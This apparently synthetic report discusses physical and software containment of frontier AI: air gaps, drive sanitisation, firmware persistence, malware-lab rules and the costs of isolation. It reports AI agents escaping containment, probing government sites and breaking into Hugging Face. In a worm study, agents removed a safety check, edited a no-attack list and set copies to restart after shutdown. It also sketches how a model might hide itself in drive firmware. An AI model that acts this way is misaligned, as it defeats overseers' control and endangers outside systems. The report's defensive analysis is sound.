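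A model could cause harm without persuading anyone to break a rule. This risk does not depend on ideas that may seem far-fetched, such as log files that hack the reader's brain, which Babcock and colleagues mention before turning to more pressing concerns. Staff on a research cluster run experiments and code that a model has suggested because that is their job, and they would do the same with a harmful suggestion that looked like good research. Reviewers can catch such a suggestion only if they understand the work well enough to see what is wrong, and this becomes harder as models overtake them.

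### Superintelligence and the case for buying time

Thiergart does not think anyone can contain a superintelligence indefinitely, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil went further, writing that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control". Neither statement is a proof, but the best reason to believe Thiergart's is that engineers cannot test a barrier against an attacker much smarter than they are. Babcock and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that anyone can invent a security system that they cannot break themselves.

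Physical limits still apply to a superintelligence, including the Shannon–Hartley theorem. A machine sealed in a shielded room, with no way for anyone to read its output, might well stay contained, but it would be useless. Thiergart's claim is more convincing for a system that people consult, since every answer gives it some influence outside.

Thiergart and Babcock and colleagues reply that containment only has to delay a model, which is fairly convincing for today's models. In OpenAI's 2026 escapes, the models used network connections that an air gap would have removed. The spies who crossed air gaps had people and computers on the outside, and could wait for someone to carry a drive across. A model with no outside help would have to arrange all of this from within. A well-run air gap would therefore probably stop a current model from acting on outside systems during a few months of testing.

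The reply is weaker for a cluster where AI systems develop their successors, which is the main use the SL5 draft is intended for. Babcock and colleagues discuss the possibility that an AI improves itself very quickly once it becomes good enough at AI research. If that happened, by the end of the period the barriers would be containing a different model from the one they were built for. The company would have to reassess its containment for each new model, using capability tests whose results the model might be able to falsify. It might also be slow to notice a failure, just as the Japanese army went eleven months without noticing one.

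To buy time, the barriers must also be ready when the dangerous models arrive. In May 2025 Thiergart thought that human-level AI might be less than two years away, and that superintelligence might follow a year or a few years later. She estimated that the work on SL5 was already about three years late.

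## Clearing and destroying retired storage and hardware

Drives and servers fail long before a company retires a whole cluster, so discarded hardware can carry data across the air gap throughout the cluster's working life. Some parts lose their data when the power goes off and others keep it for years, so a company has to know which parts keep data before it throws any away.

### Where a cluster keeps data after shutdown

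Most of the data is on the storage system's drives. According to Guo and Tomlinson, AI data centres combine large shared stores for raw text, images and video with faster drives inside the servers. The training software also often saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that let a run resume after a failure. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished weights, and one run can leave many of them.

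A single drive can be large enough to hold all of a model's weights. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) describes a retired system with 250 petabytes on 32,494 hard drives, an average of 7.7 terabytes each, so a two-terabyte set of weights would fit on one of them. Large storage systems split files across many drives, so one drive would not usually contain the whole set. But a backup, or the local drive of a server that ran the model, could hold a complete copy, and a fragment is enough to reveal a password or the code for an algorithm.

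The chips that do the computing are less of a problem. During training, an AI accelerator keeps weights and training data in high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips packaged with the processor. This memory is a kind of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away unless the chip keeps refreshing it. NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), which sets the rules for the agency's own classified equipment, accepts removing power as sufficient to sanitize DRAM and SRAM, the faster memory inside processors. Staff must also remove any backup batteries and wait 60 minutes. The manual advises holding down the power button after unplugging the machine to drain the charge left in its circuits.

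The same rule does not cover several newer kinds of memory that keep their contents without power, such as magnetic RAM. Accelerator boards and servers also have small permanent memory chips that hold firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware. A buyer can ask the manufacturer for a "statement of volatility", which lists a product's memories and whether they keep data without power. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) suggests using these statements when choosing equipment, though vendors describe volatility in different ways.

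| Where the data is | Survives loss of power? | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared storage drives | Yes | Training data, checkpoints and weights, mostly in fragments |
| Drives inside servers | Yes | Cached data, logs, possibly a whole model |
| Backup tapes and disks | Yes | Complete older copies of anything above |
| Accelerator and main memory | No, once the charge has drained | Weights and prompts, while the power is on |
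| Firmware chips | Yes | Settings and passwords; possibly hidden code |
| Network switches and routers | Usually | Passwords and a map of the internal network |

### Clear, purge and destroy

SP 800-88, by Chandramouli and Hibbard, is NIST's standard on the subject. The final text of September 2025 replaced a 2014 version but kept its three grades of treatment, which differ in how hard it would be to recover the data.

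To clear a device, staff overwrite every location that a user can reach, or reset the device to its factory state. This prevents someone from recovering the data with ordinary software. Clearing can miss data, however, because a drive often has more space than its user can reach. In an example from the July 2025 draft of the guidelines, the user can reach only 900 of a drive's 1,024 gigabytes. The drive rotates data through the other 124 gigabytes to spread the wear, so old data can remain there after the user has overwritten everything visible.

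Purging should prevent even a state-of-the-art laboratory from recovering the data, while leaving the device potentially usable. It typically relies on commands built into the drive, which can reach the hidden space. The alternative for magnetic media is degaussing, which scrambles the data with a strong magnetic field. Degaussing does not reliably erase the flash memory used in solid-state drives, and it ruins modern hard drives. Some recent hard drives also resist the fields that older degaussers produce.

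Destruction has to meet the same laboratory standard and leave the device unable to store data. Drilling a hole through a drive is not enough, because a laboratory might still read the rest. The draft advises against shredding or pulverising storage devices except for data in the lowest security categories, because storage is now so dense that a small fragment can hold a lot of data. For sensitive data, that leaves disintegration into tiny particles, melting and burning.

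The draft also discourages the old habit of overwriting hard drives many times, as many as 39 in some schemes, because the extra passes add very little protection. The current revision still covers cryptographic erasure in detail, but otherwise gives only general advice and no longer explains how to treat each type of device. NIST (2025) instead refers readers to IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or a standard their organisation has approved.

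### Cryptographic erasure

Cryptographic erasure destroys the key to encrypted data and leaves the data in place. A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it writes with a key that it generates and stores internally, and it destroys that key when staff give the erase command. Anyone who wants to read the data then has to break the encryption or guess the key, and a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

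Destroying the encryption key is much faster than overwriting the drive. A 20-terabyte hard drive that writes 250 megabytes a second would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, to overwrite once, while destroying the key takes a fraction of a second. On a cluster with tens of thousands of drives, this lets staff erase each drive where it sits instead of leaving it until someone has time.

Chandramouli and Hibbard set conditions for erasing a drive by destroying its encryption key, and these are easy to break by accident. Encryption must have been on before any sensitive data was written to the drive, and if nobody knows whether it was, staff should use another method. Staff must destroy every copy of the key, including copies in backups. Many systems protect the drive's key with a second key, and destroying the second key is enough only if no unprotected copy of the first exists.

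Inspecting a drive cannot confirm that its encryption key has been destroyed, because properly encrypted data looks like random noise whether or not a copy of the key survives. The owner has to trust the manufacturer's design. In 2018, Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel of Radboud University showed that they could recover data from several popular Samsung and Crucial solid-state drives without the password. US federal agencies may use only encryption modules that have passed testing under FIPS 140, which reduces the risk of such flaws but does not remove it.

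### Stricter rules for classified media

NSA does not accept cryptographic erasure, or any other software method, for classified media. Its rules require nearly every storage device, except memory that loses its data without power, to be demagnetised and bent, ground into particles or burned. The table compares these rules with the IEEE 2883 treatments that leave a device reusable, as summarised in *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021), a guide from Jetico, which sells wiping software.

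| Device | Treatment that can leave it reusable | NSA treatment for classified data |
|---|---|---|
| Hard drive | The drive's own sanitise command or cryptographic erasure | Degauss and then bend the platters, disintegrate, or burn above 670°C |
| Solid-state drive | Block erasure or cryptographic erasure | Disintegrate, or burn above 500°C |
| Magnetic tape | Overwriting | Degauss, disintegrate to about 2 mm, or burn above 650°C |
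| DRAM and SRAM | Removal of power | Removal of power for at least 60 minutes |

Particle size matters most for solid-state drives, which store data on small chips that can pass through a coarse shredder intact. *Hard Drives vs. SSDs*, published by the destruction-equipment maker SEM, quotes the NSA's requirement that an approved machine leave no piece with an edge longer than 2 millimetres.

Staff must also identify each drive correctly, but some solid-state drives look just like hard drives. Many hard drives made for data centres since 2012 may include flash memory, which a degausser would not erase. Some made since 2020 use a laser to heat the disk as they write. The manual currently approves only burning for these drives, and it tells staff to look for the laser-safety notice on the label.

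These rules also affect transfers across the air gap. Under a policy from NSA (2019), a magnetic or solid-state device may carry data between networks of different classification levels only once. A team that imported software every working day would use about 250 drives a year. Optical discs are cheaper, and the policy is more lenient with them if the optical drive on the more highly classified network is read-only.

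### What AI guidance asks for

AI companies do not have to follow the NSA's rules. Guo and Tomlinson analyse the storage systems of AI data centres but do not discuss what should happen to the drives after use. In a list of baseline controls for AI systems, separate from its 2024 report on model weights, RAND asks organisations to "enforce secure storage, chain-of-custody tracking, and destruction for decommissioned hardware", so that nobody can recover sensitive data or model weights from discarded or relocated equipment.

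The control is sensible but very short. It does not set a particle size or distinguish a failed drive from a working accelerator. Read literally, it would require a company to destroy even accelerators that retain no data when powered off. A company that adopts it would need to take the details from NIST or the NSA.

### One failed drive, from server to scrap

Suppose a solid-state drive fails in a server that runs a protected model. The storage software marks the drive as failed, and two authorised people go to the rack. They scan the drive's barcode, which records its manufacturer, model and serial number, and note which server it came from. If the drive still responds, they run a cryptographic erasure before removing it. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend this early erasure as an extra precaution, because it reduces the harm if the drive goes missing in transit.

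If a drive does not respond, staff cannot overwrite it or erase its key. Its encryption might still protect the data, depending on where the key is. Many self-encrypting drives unlock themselves when switched on unless the owner has set a password, so a thief who repaired one of these without a password could read it normally. If the server has to supply a password or a key from elsewhere, the repaired drive is much less useful to the thief.

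The manufacturer may offer a free replacement in return for the broken drive. Under the NIST guidelines, a drive that is exchanged under warranty and won't be returned has left the organisation's control, so it needs to be sanitised before it is sent. Sanitising a dead drive usually means destroying it, and the manufacturer may not accept the remains. The company will probably have to buy a new drive or negotiate a contract in advance that lets it keep failed ones.

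The two employees put the drive in a locked bin and record the time. Later, staff take the bin to a secure room, check the serial numbers against the list and feed the drives into a disintegrator. Mixing the debris from many drives makes reconstruction even harder.

Someone then inspects the particles to verify that the machine worked. Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish this check from validation, the decision that the treatment was good enough for the data. For example, a shredder can run without a fault but produce pieces 50% larger than the company allows. The company should then reject the result and treat the pieces again.

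For each drive, staff complete a certificate with the serial number, the method, the tool and its version, and the name and signature of the person who checked the result. The debris can go to a metal recycler.

Certificates of destruction can still mislead, because they cover only the drives that reached the disintegrator. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend recording each device when it enters the organisation, when it leaves its last place of use and when it arrives for treatment. A drive that appears in the first two records but not the third is missing, and the sooner someone compares the records, the better the chance of finding it.

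### How often disposal fails

Most of the public evidence comes from ordinary businesses and the second-hand market. In 2003 Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, then at MIT, reported on 158 used hard drives, bought mostly through online auctions. They could read 129, of which only 12 had been properly wiped. The drives contained more than 5,000 credit card numbers. The sample is small and old, and most of the drives didn't come from organisations with much to protect, so the rate is weak evidence about a well-run data centre. The study does show that many people believed they had deleted data when they hadn't.

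A drive's built-in erase command can also fail. In 2011 Michael Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego erased 12 solid-state drives, then read the memory chips directly to see whether any data remained. Eight drives reported that they supported a standard erase command. One of these encrypted its data, so the researchers could not check it, and the command worked reliably on only four of the other seven. One drive reported success with all its data intact. Overwriting a drive's whole visible space twice usually worked, but not always.

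Drives have improved since then, and newer erase commands exist. Cigent's *Verified Storage Device Sanitization as a Reliable Alternative to Device Destruction* argues that policies requiring destruction arose from studies that found built-in erase commands inconsistent, and that verified erasure has made them outdated. Cigent sells storage-security products, so it benefits if customers accept this argument.

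The best-known corporate failure resulted mostly from poor management, not drive technology. The US investment bank Morgan Stanley hired a moving and storage company with no experience of destroying data to retire thousands of drives and servers. The movers sold many of the devices to another firm, and some appeared on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. While separately replacing office equipment, the bank also lost track of 42 servers. These had encryption software, but the bank had left it switched off for years. A banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined Morgan Stanley $60 million in 2020, and its wealth-management business paid a further $35 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2022.

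In a 2026 survey by Blancco, which sells erasure software, more than 30% of enterprises reported a data leak in the previous year, and a third of the leaks came from reused drives or devices that still contained data. This implies that very roughly one in ten enterprises had a leak of this kind. Blancco has an interest in a high number, but the survey could also count only the leaks that companies knew about.

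No one is publicly known to have recovered model weights from a discarded drive. This is only mildly reassuring, because a thief who did so would have no reason to announce it.

### Ten drives in ten thousand

Even a good wiping process leaves some drives readable when a cluster is large. Suppose a company wipes 10,000 drives and each wipe has a 0.1% chance of failing. The expected number of readable drives is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If failures are independent, the chance that every drive is clean is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

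Spot checks would probably not reveal the problem. If one drive in 1,000 had failed to erase, a random check of 100 drives would find a failure only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). Under current NIST guidance, staff are no longer expected to sample drives routinely. The guidance emphasizes checking that the tool finished without errors, which is quicker and covers every drive but would have missed the drive in Wei's tests that falsely reported success.

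What a thief could learn from the ten drives depends on decisions the company made years earlier. At Alpine's average of 7.7 terabytes per drive, they could hold 77 terabytes in all. If the storage system spread one two-terabyte set of weights evenly over all 10,000 drives, the ten would together hold about 2 gigabytes of it, which is not a working model. But if one of the ten held a backup of the weights, a thief might get the whole set.

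Encrypting drives from the first day protects the data much more than a better wiping tool would. Suppose the company encrypted all 10,000 drives before storing any data on them, kept the keys on a separate server and destroyed the keys at the end. The ten drives would then contain only scrambled data. Even if a copy of the key survived for one drive in a thousand, independently of the wiping, the expected number of readable drives would fall from 10 to 0.01.

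Again, the failures may not be independent. A forgotten backup of the key server could unlock all ten drives. A fault in one manufacturer's erase command could affect thousands of identical drives, so the number left readable might be zero in one clear-out and 3,000 in the next. Combining methods that fail for different reasons, such as separately held keys and physical destruction, protects against this better than repeating either one.

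### How laboratories dispose of supercomputers

Los Alamos National Laboratory's Roadrunner was the world's fastest supercomputer as recently as 2009 and still ranked twenty-second when the laboratory switched it off in 2013. The laboratory told Ars Technica (2013) that it would shred most of the hardware because the machine had done classified calculations for many years, but that it planned to keep a few pieces for their historical interest.

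Venado, which has run OpenAI's o3 on a classified network at the same laboratory, may well end the same way. If so, its Nvidia chips will never be resold, even though most of their memory loses its data within an hour.

Oak Ridge also shredded the drives of Alpine, which had stored only unclassified research data. Workers removed all 32,494 drives, about 20 tons of hardware, by hand and put them in locked bins. A contractor's mobile shredder then tore each drive into strips a few inches long. Shredding to that size would not be enough on its own for classified data.

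The shredder took ten seconds per drive and could in theory process 3,500 a day. At that rate, shredding Alpine's drives and about 10,000 from other systems would have taken 12 days, but the job took nearly two months. Removing and moving the drives presumably took most of the time. In 2019 the laboratory had needed nine months to dispose of about 20,000 drives with its own staff, at a substantially higher cost. After Alpine, it had a business case for buying its own shredder.

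Judging by these figures, an AI company could shred a whole cluster's drives in weeks. Disintegrating solid-state drives to 2 millimetres would be slower, but removing them would take about the same labour. Disposal is therefore among the cheaper parts of physical containment, especially compared with shielded rooms and staff vetting.

### Shredding or reuse

Almost anyone can check that a drive has been destroyed. They can see the 2-millimetre particles and don't have to trust the drive's firmware or a key server's backups. Destruction also works on failed drives, which software often cannot erase.

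The case for reuse is that destruction wastes working equipment, and recycling recovers only part of its value. Oak Ridge National Laboratory gets money back for scrap metal, and its *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020) describes how the recycler of the Titan supercomputer shredded circuit boards and processors to extract gold and platinum. But most of a processor's value comes from its design and manufacture, and shredding destroys that value. Jetico recommends purging in most cases, partly to reduce electronic waste. Most companies that publish advice on this sell either erasure or destruction, and tend to recommend what they sell.

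Destroying used drives from a cluster with protected weights makes more financial sense than selling them, unless the encryption is very good. Suppose 10,000 drives would sell for $100 each, or $1 million in total, and losing the weights would cost the company the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4. Selling the drives would lose money on average if it raised the chance of losing the weights by more than about 1.3 percentage points. The added risk could be far lower than that if the keys were stored elsewhere and reliably destroyed. But the $78 million excludes the harm a thief could do with the model, as well as any penalties, and Morgan Stanley's two penalties alone came to $95 million.

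Unlike drives, accelerators lose their data when the power goes off. If 10,000 of them would sell for $10,000 each, shredding them would waste $100 million. It makes more sense to remove the drives, reload or replace the firmware chips, and keep the accelerators in use.

This is roughly what the largest buyers of AI chips already do, though for commercial reasons. According to ITPro's *The long goodnight*, they replace their chips when a new generation arrives and move the old ones to other work inside the company, such as running services for customers. For a contained cluster, this would move hardware from the isolated network to one connected to the internet, so it needs nearly as much care as a sale. Chandramouli and Hibbard also call for more scrutiny when media moves within an organisation.

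Whole machines are seldom reused. Route Fifty (2015) reported that moving and reinstalling a retired government supercomputer could cost up to $400,000. The PRObE programme, funded by the US National Science Foundation, adapted some retired machines for researchers and students who would not otherwise have had access to one. Destroying a classified machine is therefore a loss to other researchers as well as to its owner, though few such machines would have been reused anyway.

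### Could a model survive in firmware?

Wiping and shredding can also remove something an intruder or a model has left in the hardware, but the sanitisation standards were not written for that purpose. A drive whose data has been permanently erased can still have altered firmware that runs the next time someone switches it on.

In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky described a spying group that could reprogram the firmware of more than a dozen brands of hard drive, so that its tools survived reformatting. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code in a server's start-up chip can survive even if every drive is replaced. An attacker could plant this code through the baseboard management controller, the small computer used for remote repairs.

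A whole frontier model would be difficult to hide in firmware chips because of its size. Two terabytes of weights, even compressed a hundredfold to 20 gigabytes, would fill more than 300 chips of 64 megabytes each. A large cluster has that many, but they also have to hold the code that starts the servers, and something outside the chips would have to find the pieces of the model and put them together.

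A solid-state drive has more room. The 124 gigabytes of reserve space in the NIST example could hold six copies of the compressed model. To keep a copy there, a model would have to rewrite the drive's firmware so that the drive protected the hidden data and falsely reported erasing it. This would be hard to engineer, though spies have rewritten drive firmware. Running the stored model would still require a computer with powerful chips.

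A small program is a more plausible leftover than a copy of the model. A program of a few kilobytes could reopen a connection, steal passwords or leave instructions for a later model. No public evidence shows that any AI model has altered firmware to preserve itself or its work, and the leftovers from OpenAI's July incident were ordinary files.

Companies can check firmware without destroying the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, an unchangeable component that verifies the start-up software before the machine runs it. Staff who reload firmware should not rely on the suspect firmware to install its own replacement. If a model has had full control of a machine and nobody can establish what it changed, destroying the drives and replacing the firmware chips is safer and costs little compared with the accelerators.

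## Containment rules for research on self-replicating code

In autumn 2003 the University of Calgary began letting students write computer viruses in a single locked room. A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs, so one student with a floppy disk could have started an outbreak. John Aycock, who taught the course, and Ken Barker, who headed the computer science department, isolated the laboratory with an air gap, strictly controlled portable media and had every disk wiped. They published the full rules in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (2004), partly because earlier descriptions of such laboratories had covered little besides the equipment.

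### The Calgary laboratory

Staff disabled and physically disconnected the room's network sockets. The students' computers shared a small internal network with one server. The only cables leaving the room carried pictures from two ceiling cameras to a computer outside.

A strip of bright tape on the floor near the door marked the "media line". No phone, laptop, disk or USB drive could cross it, even switched off, so people left theirs in a bookcase on the near side. Aycock and Barker had first planned to let students bring disks in but not take them out, a form of one-way transfer that would have relied entirely on students obeying the rule. They dropped the plan after reviewers objected. In the final version, only Aycock and the technical staff could carry media across the line, and they had to label and decontaminate it. Students could print their code to look for errors, but the printouts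 had to stay in the room until staff shredded them.

People entered one at a time with their own key cards, which left a record of each person. Students worked in pairs, and both had to type their passwords to log in to a computer. Nobody watched the cameras live, but the stored images would have helped an investigation. The rules applied to staff too, and Aycock made a point of leaving his phone at the line where students could see him. Before students got access, they signed a legal agreement and spent about a fifth of the course on law and ethics.

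The viruses ran inside virtual machines. The server had a different operating system and type of processor from the students' computers, so a virus that escaped its virtual machine would have had trouble spreading. Each virus also had to include a mechanism that stopped it from working outside the laboratory's machines or after December 2003.

When the course ended, staff cancelled the students' key cards, wiped all the hard disks to a Canadian police standard and cleared the printer's memory. The wiping software could not run on the server, so they wiped its disks in a student machine.

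The weakest part was the plan for handling an escape. It covered only the forensic investigation, and Aycock and Barker admitted they had no reliable way to quickly reach the right people at antivirus companies.

### Objections from the antivirus industry

The antivirus industry criticized the course months before it began. In a joint statement reported by eWeek, AVIEN and AVIEWS, two linked associations of antivirus professionals, said that nobody needs to write a new virus to understand how viruses work. They said students could take apart existing viruses or write harmless programs that demonstrate a method of infection without reproducing. Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos told Times Higher Education, in *PC virus course is 'likely to backfire'* (2003), that 80,000 viruses already existed and the world did not need more escaping from universities.

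The university replied that anyone who could not write a virus could not fight one, according to InformationWeek's *University Defends Virus-Writing Class*. It also promised to use a locked laboratory with no outside connection and to destroy all removable media. Aycock compared his students to medical researchers, who must understand a disease before they can cure it. A Sophos manager quoted by Fisher (2003), in *University of Calgary to Offer Virus-Writing Class*, answered that he would not fight smallpox by creating a deadlier strain.

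Robert Vibert, who spoke for both associations, raised the objection that containment cannot address. He told ITBusiness.ca, in *Computer science class has students make malware*, that students could learn the technique in class and write a slightly different virus at home. Aycock and Barker accepted that no technical measure could prevent this, so they also relied on the legal agreement and the ethics teaching.

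More than 160 people in the industry signed a public letter against the course. Five years later, Ford and Allen (2008) wrote in *Malware teaching considered harmful?* that the course had apparently caused no immediate damage. They still thought the risk outweighed the benefit, because strict isolation reduces the chance of an accident but cannot remove it. They taught the same subject at the Florida Institute of Technology with simulations and harmless programs, and required students to promise not to write any malware (malicious software).

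Calgary's clean record is only weak evidence that its rules worked, since a few groups of students might not have caused an outbreak under laxer rules either. A similar course at Sonoma State University in California adds almost no further evidence. Schneier, in *Teaching Viruses and Worms*, reports that no new malware got out, but also that no student wrote a virus for a class project. The industry responded more warmly when Calgary added a course on spam and spyware in 2005, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*.

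### Experiments that need some internet contact

Calgary could do without the internet because its students' viruses didn't need to connect to anything outside the lab. A lot of criminal malware does little until a command server sends it instructions, so researchers who run it on an isolated computer may learn almost nothing about what it does.

*Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012) advised researchers to consider giving malware internet access and to limit the harm it could do there. At a minimum, researchers should divert spam and attempts to infect other machines, and detect and suppress attempts to overwhelm websites with traffic. They should publish their containment rules, explain how the rules may have affected the results, and ideally report any breaches. Monitoring tools should run with higher privileges than the malware so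 that the malware cannot tamper with them.

Their own experiments followed this pattern. They ran 10,670 malware samples in Windows virtual machines connected to the internet. The system allowed ordinary web traffic and the channels that malware uses to receive commands, but redirected spam and infection attempts to decoy machines in the laboratory. It also capped bandwidth and the number of simultaneous connections. A separate device monitored the traffic for breaches.

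Even this much containment can change what malware does. Rossow and colleagues saw spam programs shut themselves down when a decoy mail server accepted every message, presumably because no real server does that. Stricter containment would distort the results more, but researchers can't loosen it without putting strangers' computers at risk.

Few researchers explained how they had made this choice. Rossow and colleagues reviewed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 and found that researchers had given malware internet access in three-quarters of them. Containment was relevant to 28 of the papers, and 71% of those did not mention it. Some researchers may have had good safeguards and left them out for lack of space, but two papers reported deliberately using none. Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011), in *Practical Containment for Measuring Modern Malware Systems*, had already complained that researchers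 often treated containment superficially or ignored it. Their paper and Rossow's review share some authors, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

### Containers in the 2025 self-replication study

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the 32 AI systems asked to make working copies of themselves succeeded at least once. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, ran each trial on one physical server, where an agent started in one container and had to set up its copy in another.

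The team chose containers because they are easy to reset and changes inside one would not affect the server. For ethical reasons, the agents did not log in to a real cloud company to obtain a second machine, so the team built a local imitation of such a log-in service. Each trial had a limit of 40 minutes or two hours, depending on the model's size, after which a researcher shut the agent down. The team deleted both containers before the next trial.

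These measures protect an experiment from its own side effects better than they protect outsiders. Pan and colleagues describe their container software as a lightweight virtual machine manager, but containers lack a virtual machine's separate kernel. The agents also had to find and install missing software, so the containers presumably had access to a source of packages.

### Four layers around the 2026 AI worm

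*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that used a freely available language model, small enough to run on one graphics chip, to work out a separate attack on each machine it encountered. The researchers released the worm in 15 week-long trials on an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it copied itself to about 20 of them.

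The worm's purpose was to take administrator control of the machines it reached, so any safeguard inside those machines would have been at its mercy. The team therefore put every safeguard that it relied on outside the virtual machines, on the host computers or on supporting servers. There were four layers:

- A firewall blocked all traffic leaving a virtual machine unless a rule specifically allowed it.
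- A server answered requests for web content and software packages from a stored collection, much as OpenAI's copy of the web does. Anything not in the collection produced an ordinary error message.
- Further rules stopped the laboratory's own servers from contacting the internet, in case a request slipped through one of them.
- Each copy of the worm needed permission to start from a service on the host, which refused requests from outside the laboratory's range of network addresses.

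Another program continually checked that the rules were in place. If one was missing, the service stopped giving permission for new copies to start.

The permission check resembles the expiry date in Calgary's viruses. Guan and colleagues intended it to prevent accidents, such as a researcher starting the worm on a laptop, and they point out that a malicious person could delete it from the code. One part of the check ran inside the virtual machines and wrongly rejected two operating systems, so new copies on those systems did not start. Several times, one of the worm's agents found the faulty check, removed it and retried successfully. Agents also edited a list of machines that they were not supposed to attack. No agent got past the outer layers in any of these cases.

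Stopping the worm was harder than confining it. In one run, the team accidentally packaged the test network's administrator passwords with the worm, which then spread much faster. The researchers tried to stop every agent by hand but missed one, which took over much of the network again. In two other cases, agents had set their copies to restart after being shut down. A single control on the hosts that switched off all the virtual machines would have made it unnecessary to search for individual processes.

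Guan and colleagues also tried to limit the knowledge that could escape, which was Vibert's concern in 2003. They gave the worm no means of hiding, left important details out of the paper and restricted access to the code. Their university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request the code. It will need protection for as long as anyone keeps it, whereas Calgary wiped its students' viruses after a few months.

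### What each set of rules assumed about the code

| Rules | Connection to the outside | Main assumption about the code |
|---|---|---|
| Aycock and Barker, 2003 | None | A virus does only what its author wrote |
| Rossow and colleagues, 2012 | Filtered internet access | Researchers can recognise harmful traffic |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Not fully described; local log-in service | An agent will not attack the kernel it shares with the server |
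| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | Blocked by software rules | An agent cannot break out of a virtual machine |

Calgary's assumption does not hold for AI agents, so two of its technical safeguards fail. An agent that can edit its own code can remove its expiry date. Mixing operating systems also does little against a worm that devises a new attack for each machine, as Guan and colleagues showed on a network of Linux, Windows and smaller devices. But disconnecting sockets and banning the removal of disks work as well against a frontier model as against a student's virus, because these physical rules do not depend on what the code can do.

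The filters that Rossow and colleagues recommended are a poor fit for AI agents. They were designed to block familiar abuse, such as spam and floods of traffic, and they let ordinary web requests through. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could do serious damage with such requests. The reason for allowing internet access is also weaker, because an AI worm that carries its own model doesn't need instructions from a command server.

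Containers may have been adequate for the models that Pan and colleagues tested, which all dated from January 2025 or earlier, but they are not adequate now. The small model in the 2026 worm was given public descriptions of two newly disclosed Linux kernel flaws and gained administrator rights in 28 of 40 attempts. Some, but not all, flaws of this type let a program escape from a container.

Guan and colleagues had better reason to trust their virtual machines. Escaping from one would have required finding an unknown flaw in well-maintained software, and their model had shown no sign of being able to do that. Frontier models did find such flaws in OpenAI's red-team exercise. Supporting services were also a weak point in that exercise, and the worm's virtual machines could contact five services on the host, including one for DNS. This laboratory would probably need an air gap as well if it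 ran a frontier model. An air gap looks feasible for this kind of experiment because the team had already stored the packages and ran the model on its own chips.

Guan and colleagues recommend that independent experts review the containment of such experiments separately from the science, against minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown. Their own experience supports this, because they noticed only after the experiments that one firewall rule trusted packets' source addresses, which would have let a virtual machine send some forged messages to the host. The gap was minor and easy to close. At Calgary, outside reviewers examined the rules before any student entered the room, and their criticism led to the ban on bringing in disks.

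## What isolation costs researchers

The best figures for the cost of isolating AI research come from training that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed in the second half of 2026. They concern software isolation and other safeguards, so they are only a starting point for estimating the cost of an air gap.

### Pauses, delays and monitoring in 2026

After the July escape, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and later gave the restart date as 28 August. The pause after the September escape lasted at most eleven days. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest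 models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, so such interruptions may become regular.

Many smaller experiments also stopped. OpenAI examined each one to decide whether it could safely resume. On 18 August, staff had yet to move a significant number of them into more strongly isolated environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which means the new rules had delayed safety research too.

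OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. If monitored inference used half of a cluster's capacity, monitoring would need another 10% of the cluster's capacity.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, the total is $75 million a year. Experts quoted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) estimated that computing for OpenAI's investigation into the July incident cost $4 million to $15 million, so staff time could easily be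 the larger expense.

In November Anthropic announced another delay, this time without an incident to prompt it. It postponed the first and largest stage of its next model's training, called pretraining, by at least six weeks. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

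The six-week delay may reduce Anthropic's lead and still do little to slow AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small presumably because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the large training run waits. An air gap would slow the research itself, so it could delay progress more than this even if no training run paused.

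### How much of this was the cost of isolation

| Cost | Size | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks | Isolation, monitoring and alignment work together |
| OpenAI's largest run held back | Until 28 August | Evidence of alignment and a more secure training environment |
| OpenAI's experiments awaiting migration | Many still waiting on 18 August | Mainly isolation |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Roughly 20% of the inference compute monitored | Monitoring |
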